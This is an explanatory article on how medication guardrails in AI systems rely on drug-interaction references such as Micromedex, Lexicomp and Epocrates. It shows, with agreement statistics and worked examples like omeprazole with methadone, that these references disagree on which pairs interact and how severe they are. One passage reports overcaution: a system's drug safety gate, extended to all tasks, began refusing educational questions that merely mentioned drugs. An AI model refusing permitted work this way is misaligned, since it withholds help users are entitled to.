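# When the Reference Sources Behind AI Guardrails Disagree

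## How a medication guardrail uses a drug reference

A medication guardrail is a check that runs outside or alongside an AI model and blocks, flags or reroutes unsafe drug recommendations. AI systems that answer questions about medicines or renew prescriptions often have one. Guardrails commonly check drug combinations against a compendium, an edited drug reference such as Micromedex or Lexicomp that lists interactions and rates them. The software that looks up a patient's drugs in a compendium and returns warnings is called an interaction checker. The established compendia disagree about which pairs of drugs interact and how dangerous the interactions are, so a guardrail that uses one compendium may block a prescription that a guardrail using another would allow.

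Drug references differ on the combination of omeprazole, which reduces stomach acid, and methadone, an opioid that doctors prescribe for pain and opioid dependence. *Agreement of Different Drug-Drug Interaction Checkers for Proton Pump Inhibitors* (Carollo, Crisafulli and colleagues, 2024) compared what five checkers listed for omeprazole and related drugs in July 2023. INTERCheck WEB, an Italian service, and Epocrates rated the combination severe, a category that covers "major" and "contraindicated" interactions. Micromedex, Lexicomp and Drugs.com did not list the combination, and neither did the official product information from the US and European regulators.

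The grounds for listing it are thin. In *Effect of omeprazole on oral and intravenous RS‐methadone pharmacokinetics and pharmacodynamics*, Carlos, Du Souich and colleagues (2002) gave rats methadone by mouth, and omeprazole raised its peak blood level from about 84 to 197 nanograms per millilitre. Pain relief did not change, and omeprazole did not affect the levels of injected methadone. A second possible ground is heart rhythm. *QTc prolongation and torsades de pointes (TdP) in individuals undergoing methadone maintenance* explains that methadone blocks a potassium channel in heart muscle, which delays the heart's electrical recovery after each beat. The delay appears as a longer QT interval on an electrocardiogram and, if severe, can lead to a fatal arrhythmia. CredibleMeds, which lists drugs with this risk, has put omeprazole on its "conditional" list because the drug can lower magnesium.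 Low magnesium is among the conditions under the boxed warning in PDR's prescribing summary, *Dolophine methadone hydrochloride*. Carollo and colleagues did not assess the explanatory notes behind the ratings, so it is unclear which of these grounds, if any, the INTERCheck and Epocrates ratings are based on.

### Interactions and compendium entries

*Similarity and consistency assessment of three major online drug–drug interaction resources* (Kontsioti, Maskell and colleagues, 2022) defines a drug interaction as a change in the effect of one or more medicines because the patient is also taking others. A stronger effect may cause an adverse reaction, and a weaker one may leave the illness untreated.

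Some interactions work through metabolism. The same liver enzyme, CYP2C19, breaks down both omeprazole and the antidepressant citalopram. When patients took the two together, their exposure to one of citalopram's two mirror-image forms doubled, according to Medsafe (2014), New Zealand's medicines regulator. High doses of citalopram can lengthen the QT interval, so Medsafe recommends at most 20 mg a day for patients on omeprazole. Other interactions occur without any change in drug levels, because the two drugs' effects add up. Methadone and benzodiazepines both slow the central nervous system. *Methadone in Cancer-Related Neuropathic Pain* cites an opioid maintenance programme in which methadone doses above 120 mg a day, combined with benzodiazepines, increased the risk of overdose.

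A compendium entry for an interaction pair has up to four parts. The listing shows only that the pair appears in the compendium. The severity rating grades the harm. In Micromedex, for example, a "major" interaction may threaten life or require medical intervention. The evidence grade describes how well the interaction is documented. The British National Formulary, for example, separates interactions based on formal studies from those based on a few case reports or on theory alone. Management advice covers what the clinician should do, such as avoid the combination, adjust a dose or monitor the patient. Not every compendium supplies all four parts. Shareef, Sridhar and colleagues (2026), in *Screening for Potential Drug–Drug Interactions in Patients Receiving Anticoagulant Therapy*, found no evidence grades in Drugs.com.

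The severity scales also differ in kind. The Micromedex grades below come from Kontsioti and colleagues, and the grades for the other three come from *Retrospective cohort observation on psychotropic drug-drug interaction and identification utility* (Pinkoh, Rodsiri and Wainipitapong, 2023).

| Compendium | Grades, most serious first |
|---|---|
| Micromedex | Contraindicated; major; moderate; minor |
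| Lexicomp | X (avoid combination); D (consider changing therapy); C (monitor); B (no action needed); A (no known interaction) |
| Epocrates | Contraindicated; avoid or use alternative; monitor or modify therapy; caution advised |
| Drugs.com | Major; moderate; minor; unknown |

Micromedex grades drug interactions by the harm they can cause, while Epocrates grades them by what the clinician should do, so anyone comparing the two has to decide which grades match. None of these scales gives the probability that a particular patient will be harmed, and clinicians notice the omission. One professional in *Factors Influencing Health Care Professionals' Perceptions of Frequent Drug–Drug Interaction Alerts* asked, "It's major for who? For how many people?"

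A missing entry is harder to interpret than a low rating. Checkers typically list only the pairs of drugs that interact, so a pair may be absent because the editors examined it and found nothing of concern, or because they never examined it. *Unveiling Drug-Drug Interactions in Dental Patients* reports that the checker in DrugBank, a large database that many researchers use, carries a warning that "No interactions found" does not establish that there is no interaction.

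### The lookup, step by step

Suppose a patient takes methadone and an AI system proposes omeprazole for heartburn. A guardrail that uses a compendium would go through roughly these steps.

1. It collects the patient's drug list and adds the proposed drug. If the record omits the methadone, no later step can make up for it. PharmGraph-Auditor, the prescription-checking system of Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Hybrid Knowledge-Grounded Framework for Safety and Traceability in Prescription Verification*, reports missing patient data as "information gaps" for this reason.

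2. It matches each name to a standard ingredient, often through RxNorm, a US vocabulary of drug names. *GRAIN* (2026), a design for an AI system that recommends medicines, converts the product codes on prescriptions into RxNorm entries and then into ingredients. Kontsioti and colleagues mapped both metoprolol tartrate and metoprolol succinate to metoprolol, but had to drop names as vague as "insulins". Matching can fail on ordinary names too. *An Interactive Platform for Unified Assessment of Drug-Drug Interactions* (2025) combined exact matches, near-spellings, synonyms and manual corrections, and still matched only 86.4% of the drug names in one dataset to DrugBank.

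3. It queries the compendium for every pair. A list of *n* drugs contains *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs. The patients on anticoagulants whom Shareef and colleagues studied had about nine drugs each on average, and nine drugs make 36 pairs. Checkers of this kind consider two drugs at a time, so they miss effects that arise only from three or more together.

4. It compares each severity rating with a threshold. *MedConsultBench* (2026), a test for AI systems that conduct medical consultations, counts a pair as high-risk if its rating is major or contraindicated.

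5. It acts on the result. *ElephantBroker* (2026), a general framework for AI agents, has five outcomes: let the action pass, warn, block, hold it for human approval, or require the agent to supply evidence first. Holding an action for human approval is a form of escalation, which means passing the case from the automated system to a person who decides.

The choice of compendium determines the outcome at the third step. If the guardrail uses Epocrates, the query for omeprazole and methadone returns a severe rating, which exceeds the threshold, so the guardrail stops the prescription. If it uses Micromedex, the same query returns nothing and the prescription goes through, even though the patient, the name matching and the threshold are the same. A stricter threshold would not stop the prescription, because there is no rating to compare with it.

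Better engineering around the lookup does not remove this dependence. *Governing Actions, Not Agents* (Salfeld-Nebgen, 2026) describes a gate that blocks prescriptions by default. It permits one only when separate outside services have each confirmed a condition, such as that the drug combination is clear of interactions. The gate verifies that the right service signed the confirmation, that it belongs to this request and that it has not expired. It cannot verify that the confirmation is true, and the paper lists the integrity of the services as a foundational assumption. A service using Micromedex and one using Epocrates could each accurately report what its reference says about omeprazole and methadone, yet the gate would permit the prescription with one service and block it with the other.

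Some guardrails don't consult a drug reference when they check a prescription. In *MedGuardBench*, Khosravi, Wen and colleagues (2026) trained language models to read a patient's profile and a prescription and classify the prescription as safe or unsafe. The references were used earlier, when Anthropic's Claude wrote the 5,001 training and test scenarios from Drugs.com and DrugBank documents. Claude was instructed to use only the constraints stated in those documents.

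### Warnings and automatic blocks

Hospital software usually shows the prescriber a warning, which they can dismiss. Dismissing it without changing the prescription is called an alert override, and overrides are very common. *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system* reports that prescribers at a large teaching hospital overrode 88.2% of 38,409 "very severe" alerts between 2019 and 2021. Some of those alerts were false alarms because the software didn't account for patient data such as QT measurements.

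An automatic block stops an action before it happens. In *Safeguarding Agentic AI in Radiology Workflows* (2026), the checks run immediately before an AI agent saves a document or sends a request. If a check blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and may revise the action up to twice. *MDIA* (2026), a system for answering medical queries, has a drug safety gate that refuses to produce a dangerous document, or adds a warning when refusal would be too strong. When its developers tried extending the gate from writing tasks to all tasks, the system's benchmark score fell by 13.8 percentage points on a sample of 50 cases because the model began to refuse educational questions that merely mentioned drugs.

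BCCSU's *Medications with Potential to Prolong QT Interval* advises Canadian prescribers to review a patient's other QT-prolonging drugs before starting or refilling methadone. A prescriber who has done that review and seen a normal electrocardiogram can dismiss a warning about combining omeprazole with methadone in a few seconds. When an AI system handles the refill and the guardrail blocks it automatically, nobody with that knowledge checks the compendium's warning first.

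### Measuring errors and agreement

Three measures describe how often a guardrail errs. Suppose it checks 1,000 drug pairs, of which 100 are dangerous for the patients concerned.

| | Dangerous | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guardrail warns | 80 | 90 | 170 |
| Guardrail passes | 20 | 810 | 830 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity, also known as recall, is the share of dangerous pairs that trigger a warning, here 80 of 100, or 80%. The other 20 are missed dangers. The false alarm rate is the share of harmless pairs that trigger a warning, here 90 of 900, or 10%. Precision is the share of warnings that are correct, here 80 of 170, or 47%. Precision depends heavily on how rare dangerous pairs are. If only 10 of the 1,000 pairs were dangerous, the same sensitivity and false alarm rate would produce 8 correct warnings and 99 false ones, for a precision of about 7%.

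High sensitivity alone does not show that a guardrail can tell unsafe cases from safe ones. Khosravi and colleagues tested Llama-Guard-2-8B, a general safety model, before training it on prescriptions. It caught 97.4% of the unsafe cases but also flagged 80.3% of the safe ones.

All three measures depend on a ground truth, the answers that the tester treats as correct. A tester using Epocrates as the answer key would count a warning about omeprazole and methadone among the 80 correct ones. A tester who used Micromedex and assumed that any pair missing from it was harmless would count the same warning among the 90 false alarms.

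To compare compendia with each other, without declaring any of them correct, researchers use chance-corrected agreement. The simple percentage of matching answers is misleading, since two checkers that list few drugs will agree on most pairs just by leaving them out. The usual correction is kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means the agreement expected by chance. For example, out of 100 possible pairs, two checkers might both list 2, each list 4 that the other omits, and both omit the remaining 90. They agree on 92 pairs, so observed agreement is 0.92. Each checker lists 6% of the pairs, so chance agreement is 0.06 × 0.06 + 0.94 × 0.94, or about 0.89, and kappa is only 0.29.

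Gwet's AC1 uses the same formula as kappa but estimates chance agreement differently. When nearly all the answers fall into one category, chance agreement approaches 1 in kappa, which leaves little room for a good score, but becomes small in AC1. For the two checkers above, chance agreement in AC1 is about 0.11, and AC1 is 0.91. A kappa from one study is therefore not comparable with an AC1 from another. Carollo and colleagues calculated both on their omeprazole data and got an AC1 of 0.23 and a Fleiss kappa, the version for more than two raters, of 0.06. The verbal labels also vary. Pinkoh and colleagues call a kappa of 0.3 "fair", while an AC1 of 0.3 counts as poor on the scale Carollo and colleagues use.

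### Four answers to a conflict

The builder of a guardrail can respond to disagreement between drug references in four main ways. The first is to rely on a single reference, perhaps through a commercial service that connects it to AI agents. The guardrail would then allow omeprazole with methadone if it used Micromedex and block the pair if it used Epocrates. The second is to merge several references. Only two of the five checkers list this pair, so it would trigger a warning under a union rule (warn if any source lists it) but not under a majority rule (warn if more than half do). The third is to send the conflict to a pharmacist or doctor, who would look at the patient's magnesium level and electrocardiogram before deciding about the omeprazole. The fourth is to tell the user that two checkers rate the combination severe and three do not list it, and let the user decide.

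## How much the drug references disagree

Researchers have compared drug interaction compendia for more than twenty years and keep finding that most of the interaction pairs in the combined references appear in only one of them. In the autumn of 2001, Abarca, Malone and colleagues chose the four compendia that they thought health professionals used most. They collected the 406 pairs that at least one of the four placed in its highest severity grade. *Compendia disagree on drug-drug interactions*, a news report on the study, which appeared in 2004, states that 291 of these pairs had the highest grade in only one compendium, 71 in two, 35 in three and 9 in all four.

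The other compendia may have given some of the 291 pairs a lower rating and may not have listed others at all. Most later studies avoid this ambiguity by measuring listing and severity separately. Vitry compared four compendia in 2007, and Kontsioti and colleagues cite that comparison as one of the early studies that found significant discrepancies in severity ratings. Vitry also found that the compendia graded the evidence for interactions inconsistently.

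### Comparisons of whole databases

Later researchers used software to compare entire databases. *Comparison of three commercial knowledge bases for detection of drug-drug interactions* (Fung, Kapusnik-Uner and colleagues, 2017) examined First Databank, Micromedex and Multum, which supplies the interaction checker on Drugs.com. The study counted pairs of "clinical drugs", each meaning an ingredient in a particular strength and form, such as a 20 mg omeprazole capsule. The three databases held 8.6 million different pairs between them, of which 79% appeared in only one database and 5% in all three. First Databank was by far the smallest, with 1.6 million pairs against 4.5 million in Micromedex and 4.8 million in Multum.

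Counting products gives extra weight to ingredients that come in many products. If two interacting ingredients each come in ten, their interaction counts as 100 pairs. Kontsioti and colleagues avoided this by counting pairs of ingredients and still got almost the same result. They compared the British National Formulary (BNF), Micromedex and the Thesaurus, which is the French medicines agency's official list of interactions. Together the three contained 121,351 pairs, of which 78% appeared in only one source, 16% in two and 6% in all three.

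Much of that gap arises because the references cover different drugs. Micromedex had interaction entries for 1,967 ingredients, about twice as many as the BNF or the Thesaurus, probably because those two include only medicines licensed in their own countries. Kontsioti and colleagues repeated the count using only the 690 ingredients that appeared in all three, which left 44,719 pairs. The share of pairs in only one source fell to 56%, and the share in all three rose to 16%.

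In the full comparison, 94,708 pairs appeared in only one source. Of these, 24,951 involved two drugs that all three sources covered. The other 69,757, or nearly three quarters, involved at least one drug that was missing from at least one source's interaction entries. These gaps in coverage do little harm if the guardrail only checks drugs sold in the country its reference was written for. They could matter more for a chatbot that answers questions from people in many countries.

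Differences in coverage cannot explain the rest of the disagreement, and some of the omissions that Kontsioti and colleagues found involve serious interactions. The Thesaurus did not list the cancer drug sunitinib with ondansetron, an anti-nausea drug, although both lengthen the QT interval. Micromedex did not list the antifungal voriconazole with tadalafil, a drug for erectile dysfunction, although voriconazole raises exposure to tadalafil.

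### Comparisons of particular drugs and patients

Studies of single drug classes show the same pattern. Carollo and colleagues found 518 drugs that at least one of their five checkers or the official product information listed as interacting with omeprazole. Only 31 of them appeared in all five checkers. INTERCheck WEB had the longest list, at 292 drugs, followed by Drugs.com with 201, Lexicomp with 172, Epocrates with 138 and Micromedex with 89. The official product information named just 26 drugs, and each checker listed only 20 to 24 of them.

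The databases also disagree about the combinations that doctors actually prescribe. Shareef and colleagues studied 130 prescriptions from a public hospital in the United Arab Emirates, all of which included an anticoagulant, a drug that prevents blood clots. They entered each patient's full drug list into Micromedex, Lexicomp and Drugs.com, which returned 1,143 different interaction pairs. Of these, 799 (70%) appeared in only one database, 237 in two and 107 in all three. Drugs.com alone accounted for 382 of the 799, Lexicomp for 284 and Micromedex for 133. The 70% share is lower than in the comparisons of whole databases but still large.

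Two European comparisons found somewhat more overlap. *Drug-drug interactions with oral anticoagulants* covers six anticoagulants in three databases that Swiss clinicians use, and 13% of the 2,496 interactions appeared in all three. *Screening for severe drug-drug interactions in patients with multiple sclerosis* also used three databases and found 19% of 1,684 drug pairs in all of them.

Newer studies still find that the references disagree. *A comparison of five different drug-drug interaction checkers*, published in September 2025, found low agreement on which interactions to list for SSRIs, a common class of antidepressants, and on how severe those interactions are. A July 2026 study of patients in Vietnam, *Herbal medicine use disclosure, database-flagged potential herb-drug interactions*, used four databases to check for interactions between the patients' herbal remedies and their medicines.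 Of 120 herb-drug pairs, 104 appeared in only one database and 2 appeared in all four.

The table gathers the results on listing.

| Study | References compared | Pairs found | In one reference only | In all references |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abarca and colleagues (highest severity grade only) | Four compendia, including Micromedex | 406 | 72% | 2% |
| Fung and colleagues | First Databank, Micromedex, Multum | 8.6 million (products) | 79% | 5% |
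| Kontsioti and colleagues, all drugs | BNF, Thesaurus, Micromedex | 121,351 | 78% | 6% |
| Kontsioti and colleagues, drugs that all three cover | BNF, Thesaurus, Micromedex | 44,719 | 56% | 16% |
| *Screening for severe drug-drug interactions in patients with multiple sclerosis* | Stockley's, Drugs.com, MediQ | 1,684 | 53% | 19% |
| *Drug-drug interactions with oral anticoagulants* | Lexicomp, Pharmavista, MediQ | 2,496 | 64% | 13% |
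| Carollo and colleagues, omeprazole | INTERCheck WEB, Micromedex, Lexicomp, Epocrates, Drugs.com | 518 | – | 6% |
| Shareef and colleagues | Micromedex, Lexicomp, Drugs.com | 1,143 | 70% | 9% |
| *Herbal medicine use disclosure, database-flagged potential herb-drug interactions* | Four databases | 120 | 87% | 2% |

The rows are not strictly comparable, because a pair is less likely to appear in every reference when a study includes more of them. The 6% that Carollo and colleagues found across five checkers therefore does not necessarily indicate worse agreement than the 9% that Shareef and colleagues found across three.

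No checker consistently lists the most interactions. INTERCheck WEB listed the most for every stomach acid drug that Carollo and colleagues studied. According to earlier research that the SSRI comparison cites, it listed the fewest of five checkers for each of four newer anticoagulants. A builder who chose INTERCheck WEB for its long list of omeprazole interactions would get the shortest list of the five for those anticoagulants.

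### Severity ratings

For drug pairs listed in more than one of their three databases, Fung and colleagues found more agreement than disagreement in the severity rankings, especially for contraindicated pairs. They concluded that severity ratings vary less than earlier studies had suggested.

The results from Shareef and colleagues look much worse than the earlier finding but are compatible with it. For the 107 pairs that all three databases listed, the kappa for severity was only 0.16, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance. All three gave the same rating to 39 pairs, 29 moderate and 10 major. The published counts imply that any two of the databases agreed more often than not, on about 56% of the shared pairs. But most of the ratings were moderate or major, so two databases that assigned ratings at random in the same proportions would agree on about 48%, which is why the kappa is low.

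Micromedex tended to rate interactions as more severe than the other two references did. It rated 65 of the 107 shared pairs major, compared with 24 for Drugs.com and 17 for Lexicomp. Micromedex rated the combination of the cholesterol drug atorvastatin and the anticoagulant dabigatran major and advised against it, while Lexicomp and Drugs.com rated it minor and recommended no action. For the anticoagulant apixaban with the painkiller diclofenac, the rating was major in Micromedex, moderate in Drugs.com and minor in Lexicomp.

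The databases differ on which drug pairs are worse, as well as on how strictly they grade overall. Shareef and colleagues also calculated rank correlations, which measure whether two databases put the pairs in the same order of severity, regardless of how strict each one is. A correlation of 1 would mean the same order. The correlation was about 0.28 between Micromedex and each of the other two, and 0.48 between Lexicomp and Drugs.com. A builder could correct for differences in strictness by using a different threshold for each reference, but this would remove only part of the conflict.

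The difference in strictness was even larger in the multiple sclerosis study. Stockley's, a British reference, listed 706 pairs and rated 264 of them severe. MediQ, a Swiss database, listed 1,161 pairs and rated 10 severe. MediQ rated 110 pairs mild that Stockley's rated severe. Stockley's and Drugs.com gave the same rating 60% of the time, but MediQ matched either of them less than a quarter of the time.

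Kontsioti and colleagues compared a much larger set of shared pairs, 6,970 in all. They treated a rating as "critical" if it was severe in the BNF, contraindicated or not recommended in the Thesaurus, or contraindicated or major in Micromedex. By this definition, 82% of the shared pairs were critical in Micromedex, 52% in the Thesaurus and 43% in the BNF. All three sources rated 1,768 pairs (25%) as critical, compared with about 19% expected if their critical ratings were independent. The BNF's share is low partly because about 65% of all its pairs had "unknown" severity, which the study counted as not critical.

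The references overlapped more on the pairs they rated dangerous. Only 28% of the BNF's pairs appeared in Micromedex, but 48% of the pairs that the BNF rated severe were also rated critical in Micromedex. The references still disagreed about some well-known combinations. The BNF and Micromedex gave high severity ratings to the antidepressant paroxetine with the opioid tramadol, because paroxetine weakens tramadol's pain relief and the two together can cause serotonin syndrome, a dangerous excess of serotonin activity. The 2019 Thesaurus put the pair at its lowest level, but the 2020 edition raised it to "not recommended".

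One reference can also list more interactions than another but rate fewer of them severe. For omeprazole, Drugs.com listed more than twice as many interacting drugs as Micromedex, but rated 22 of the combinations severe, compared with 69 in Micromedex. A guardrail that used Drugs.com instead of Micromedex would therefore warn about more of these drugs if it warned about every listed pair, but block fewer if it blocked only severe pairs.

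### How the denominator changes an agreement score

Some of the agreement scores in these studies are below zero. Carollo and colleagues quote a score of −0.09 for the study by Abarca and colleagues, and the study of herbal remedies reports a kappa of −0.065. Negative scores like these can result simply from which pairs the researchers chose to count, so they don't necessarily show that the references agree less often than they would by chance.

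Suppose one reference lists 60 drug pairs, another lists 50, and 30 pairs appear in both, so together they list 80 different pairs. A researcher could calculate agreement on those 80 pairs alone or on every pair that the drugs under study could form. If there were 1,000 possible pairs, 920 of them would appear in neither reference.

| | Counting 80 listed pairs | Counting 1,000 possible pairs |
|---|---|---|
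| Both references list the pair | 30 | 30 |
| Only reference A lists it | 30 | 30 |
| Only reference B lists it | 20 | 20 |
| Neither lists it | 0 | 920 |
| Observed agreement | 37.5% | 95% |
| Chance agreement, as kappa estimates it | 56% | 90% |
| Kappa | −0.43 | 0.52 |
| Gwet's AC1 | −0.10 | 0.94 |

The references are identical in both columns, yet kappa moves from well below chance to a respectable score. The formula shows why. Let *a* be the number of pairs that both references list, *b* and *c* the numbers that only A or only B lists, and *d* the number that neither lists. Then:

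κ = 2(*ad* − *bc*) / [(*a* + *b*)(*b* + *d*) + (*a* + *c*)(*c* + *d*)]

If the researcher counts only listed pairs, *d* is zero and the numerator becomes −2*bc*. Kappa is then negative whenever each reference lists at least one pair that the other omits, even if the two references agree on thousands of others. As *d* grows, kappa rises towards 2*a*/(2*a* + *b* + *c*), which is 60/110 or about 0.55 in this example, while AC1 rises towards 1.

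Neither denominator is clearly right, since a missing entry is ambiguous. Carollo and colleagues left out the drugs that no source listed, because there are so many that including them would have made the checkers appear to agree closely. A simple overlap share avoids the problem, since 30 of the 80 listed pairs is 37.5% however many unlisted pairs there are, so the earlier table gives shares instead of agreement scores.

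Even without those drugs, most of the agreement that Carollo and colleagues measured comes from shared omissions. Their AC1 of 0.23 for omeprazole implies that two checkers gave the same answer, on average, for about 58% of the 518 drugs. In roughly three quarters of those cases, both checkers omitted the drug.

The denominator also helps explain an odd result in the same study. The AC1 for all five checkers together was between 0.23 and 0.27, but every comparison of two checkers was below zero. The lowest score was −0.77, for INTERCheck WEB and Epocrates on the stomach acid drug pantoprazole. Carollo and colleagues suggest that adding checkers produces more matches by chance, and that agreement among some checkers offsets disagreement among others. But INTERCheck WEB listed 278 drugs for pantoprazole and Epocrates listed 69, out of about 420 in the full set. Even if the two lists had no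 drugs in common, both checkers would have omitted about 70 drugs, and counting those omissions as matches would have kept the score above roughly −0.6. The score could reach −0.77 only if the two-checker comparison excluded the drugs that neither checker listed, which by itself lowers the score.

Other studies use the same name for different measurements. The kappa of 0.16 from Shareef and colleagues covers only pairs that all three databases list, so it measures agreement on severity but not on whether a pair is listed. *Potential drug-drug interaction risks of selective serotonin reuptake inhibitors in outpatients*, published in October 2026, includes "none" as a fifth severity grade. If one database omits a pair and the other rates it moderate, the study counts that as a disagreement over severity, so its score combines listing and severity.

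*Potential Drug Interactions in Adults Living in Manaus* (2022) reports a much higher kappa of 0.631 between UpToDate and Micromedex. It measured agreement by patient instead of by drug pair, based on whether each database found any interaction among a patient's drugs. UpToDate found interactions in 329 patients and Micromedex in 227, with 212 patients in common. On this measure, the databases agree about a patient even if they warn about different pairs of drugs, so their agreement would be of little help to a prescriber deciding which drug to stop.

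One way around the problem is to choose the pairs without consulting the references. For *Assessing Consistency of Drug-Drug Interaction-Related Information Across Various Drug Information Resources*, a committee of doctors and pharmacists listed 50 drug pairs that are common in the United Arab Emirates, and the researchers then looked up those pairs in eight references. A pair that no reference mentions therefore stays in the count, and the number of such pairs reflects what people are prescribed.

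A low score on any of these measures means that a guardrail's verdict will often depend on which reference it uses. The score doesn't show which reference is wrong, and references with a high score can still be wrong. When Abarca and colleagues published a table of the drug pairs that had the highest grade in three or four compendia, David Juurlink, a physician and drug safety researcher in Toronto, said it had a "disconnect from clinical reality". He pointed out that it left out well-known dangers, such as combining ACE inhibitors (a type of blood pressure drug) with diuretics that make the body retain potassium.

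### From database entries to alerts

Most of the millions of pairs in these databases will rarely or never occur in a patient, so a guardrail's builder needs to know how often the references would differ in daily use. Fung and colleagues simulated this by running their three databases on a set of prescriptions. First Databank would have produced 25 alerts per 1,000 prescriptions, Multum 84, and Micromedex 145, almost six times as many as First Databank.

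They ran the same test with a short list of highly significant interactions from the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), a US federal agency. Each database covered at least 99.8% of the alerts that the ONC list would have generated. The commercial databases agreed almost completely on including these interactions, so the large differences in alert volume came from the other interactions they list. This is the best evidence that the databases disagree mostly about less important pairs, although it covers only the interactions on the ONC list.

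Free sources did worse on a longer list. *Evaluating drug-drug interaction information in NDF-RT and DrugBank* tested DrugBank and NDF-RT, a US government drug vocabulary, against 360 critical interactions. Each covered about 60% of them, while Multum covered 91%. A guardrail that relies on DrugBank, or that must catch interactions beyond the federal list, may therefore still miss some, despite the near-perfect coverage of that list.

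Shareef and colleagues collected 130 prescriptions. Micromedex found at least one interaction in 110 of them, Lexicomp in 114 and Drugs.com in 115. The databases differed much more on how many interactions were major. When the researchers counted every occurrence of a major interaction, they found 343 in Micromedex, 114 in Drugs.com and 64 in Lexicomp. A guardrail set to block major interactions would have been triggered more than five times as often with Micromedex as with Lexicomp for the same prescriptions.

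## Why the references disagree

Citalopram, an antidepressant, and ibuprofen, a painkiller, each raise the risk of bleeding in the stomach and gut, and the risk is higher when a patient takes both. *Screening for severe drug-drug interactions in patients with multiple sclerosis* reports that Stockley's rated the combination severe, Drugs.com moderate and MediQ mild. These ratings can differ without any of them being wrong, because a severity rating combines judgments about whether the interaction occurs, how bad the harm could be, how often it happens and whether a doctor can prevent it. Editors who accept the same facts can still choose different ratings if one thinks mainly about the worst outcome and another about how rare it is.

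Other disagreements concern facts. Sometimes nobody has done the study that would settle the matter, and sometimes a reference is out of date or mistaken. In other cases, the references only appear to disagree because of how they were compared.

### Thin evidence

Researchers have tested few drug interactions in controlled studies of the patients who would take the drugs. *Consensus Recommendations for Systematic Evaluation of Drug–Drug Interaction Evidence* (Scheife, Hines and colleagues, 2015) describes the usual evidence as case reports, reviews of past records and extrapolation from laboratory work. Editors therefore have to decide how much evidence is enough to list an interaction, and their standards differ.

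Merative's *Micromedex® solutions drug interactions policy*, published in December 2023, accepts as evidence a human study of six or more subjects, or a case report that scores at least 5 on a scale rating the probability that an interaction caused the event. It excludes interactions supported only by laboratory or animal data, and most that involve weak or moderate effects on drug-metabolising enzymes. The rat study in which omeprazole raised methadone levels would therefore not be enough to list that pair, which may be why Micromedex omits it.

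The heart rhythm argument for listing omeprazole with methadone is harder to dismiss under the same rules, because Micromedex includes drug pairs with additive effects on the QT interval. Its editors may not have counted omeprazole as a QT-prolonging drug, since it affects the interval only indirectly, by lowering magnesium.

Strict criteria for listing interactions also change the mix of severity ratings. Micromedex had the shortest list of omeprazole interactions but rated most of them severe, as one would expect of a reference that leaves out weak and theoretical interactions. But strict listing criteria cannot explain why Micromedex gave higher severity ratings than Lexicomp and Drugs.com to pairs that all three list.

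Experts disagree about what evidence is needed to establish that two drugs interact. Ng Gibson, Koh and Talic are surveying clinicians, researchers and others to develop STAR-DDI, a reporting guideline for interaction checkers. In the first round, 25% of respondents thought that a set of more than five case reports was important in deciding whether an interaction exists, and 44% thought it was not. For animal and laboratory data, a third answered important, a third unimportant and a third unsure. Support for case reports rose to 56% in the second round, still short of the 75% needed for consensus. Some of that rise may reflect a change in who answered, because new participants could join at each round.

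Individual editors also have their own habits. *Information needs for making clinical recommendations about potential drug-drug interactions* reports that the ten experts interviewed used personal rules of thumb to judge studies. For example, they put more trust in a report that gave the size of an effect in numbers than in one that called it a "substantial increase".

### Extending a finding to a whole class

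When nobody has studied a pair of drugs together, editors may reason from a related drug. They identify how the known interaction works, check whether other drugs in the class work the same way, and list those that do. Scheife and colleagues consider this reasonable for most interactions in which two drugs' effects add up or oppose each other. For instance, nobody has tested alcohol with every benzodiazepine, but doctors assume that they all interact with it.

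The same reasoning sometimes applies to changes in drug levels. Anti-inflammatory painkillers (NSAIDs) can reduce blood flow through the kidneys, which slows the removal of lithium, a drug for bipolar disorder. All NSAIDs share the action that causes this, so Scheife and colleagues think the warning probably applies to the whole class, even though doctors have not reported lithium poisoning with each one.

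More often, drugs in the same class change another drug's level by very different amounts. The antifungals itraconazole and ketoconazole raise exposure to triazolam, a sleeping pill, 27-fold and 22-fold, while fluconazole, from the same class, raises it 4.4-fold. An editor who writes one entry for the whole class will give all three the same rating, but one who assesses each drug separately may rate fluconazole lower or recommend a different action.

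One decision about a class of drugs can produce many disagreements at once. *Evaluating drug-drug interaction information in NDF-RT and DrugBank* checks both sources against 360 critical interactions that an expert panel chose for the US government. Of these, 23 pair irinotecan, a cancer drug, with a drug that inhibits the enzyme CYP3A4. NDF-RT listed one of the 23 pairs and DrugBank listed five. The 22 that NDF-RT omitted make up about a seventh of all the pairs it missed. Counts of disagreeing pairs therefore exaggerate the number of separate questions on which editors differ.

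An evidence grade doesn't always show that an editor has extended a finding in this way. According to *Potential drug-drug interactions of antiretrovirals and antimicrobials detected by three databases*, the Micromedex grade "fair" can mean either that the evidence for the pair is poor or that the evidence is good but concerns a pharmacologically similar drug. A guardrail that uses only the grade cannot determine whether anyone has studied the patient's own drugs together.

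### Different scales

Some of the disagreement comes from comparing scales that grade harm with scales that grade management. Somogyi-Végh, Ludányi and colleagues (2019), in *Countrywide prevalence of critical drug interactions in Hungarian outpatients*, compared five rating systems on 39 interactions that experts consider dangerous. One of the five, the Operational Classification of Drug Interactions (ORCA), grades drug pairs by how to manage them. The definitions of the top two grades show how hard the systems are to compare.

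| Rating system | Highest grade | Next grade |
|---|---|---|
| Lexicomp | X: avoid combination | D: consider changing therapy |
| Medscape | Contraindicated | Serious: use an alternative |
| Drugs.com | Major: avoid, risk outweighs benefit | Moderate: usually avoid, use only under special circumstances |
| Janusmed (Sweden) | D: best avoided | C: manageable, for example by adjusting the dose |
| ORCA | Class 1: risk outweighs benefit | Class 2: use only under special circumstances |

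The references roughly agree on what their highest grade means, but not on the next grade down. Drugs.com defines a "moderate" interaction as one to avoid in most cases, while Janusmed defines a C as one that a doctor can handle. A guardrail that blocks only major interactions would therefore allow pairs that Drugs.com usually advises against. The letter grades are also easy to confuse, since D is the highest grade in Janusmed but the second highest in Lexicomp.

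An interaction's grade for harm could be far from its grade for management. Enoxaparin, an anticoagulant, and ramipril, a blood pressure drug, can both raise potassium. Very high potassium can stop the heart, but a blood test will usually detect the rise before that happens. Stockley's rated this pair severe, Drugs.com moderate and MediQ mild. These ratings would make sense if Stockley's editors were considering the worst outcome and MediQ's editors the ease of monitoring, but the published comparison doesn't establish that this was the reason.

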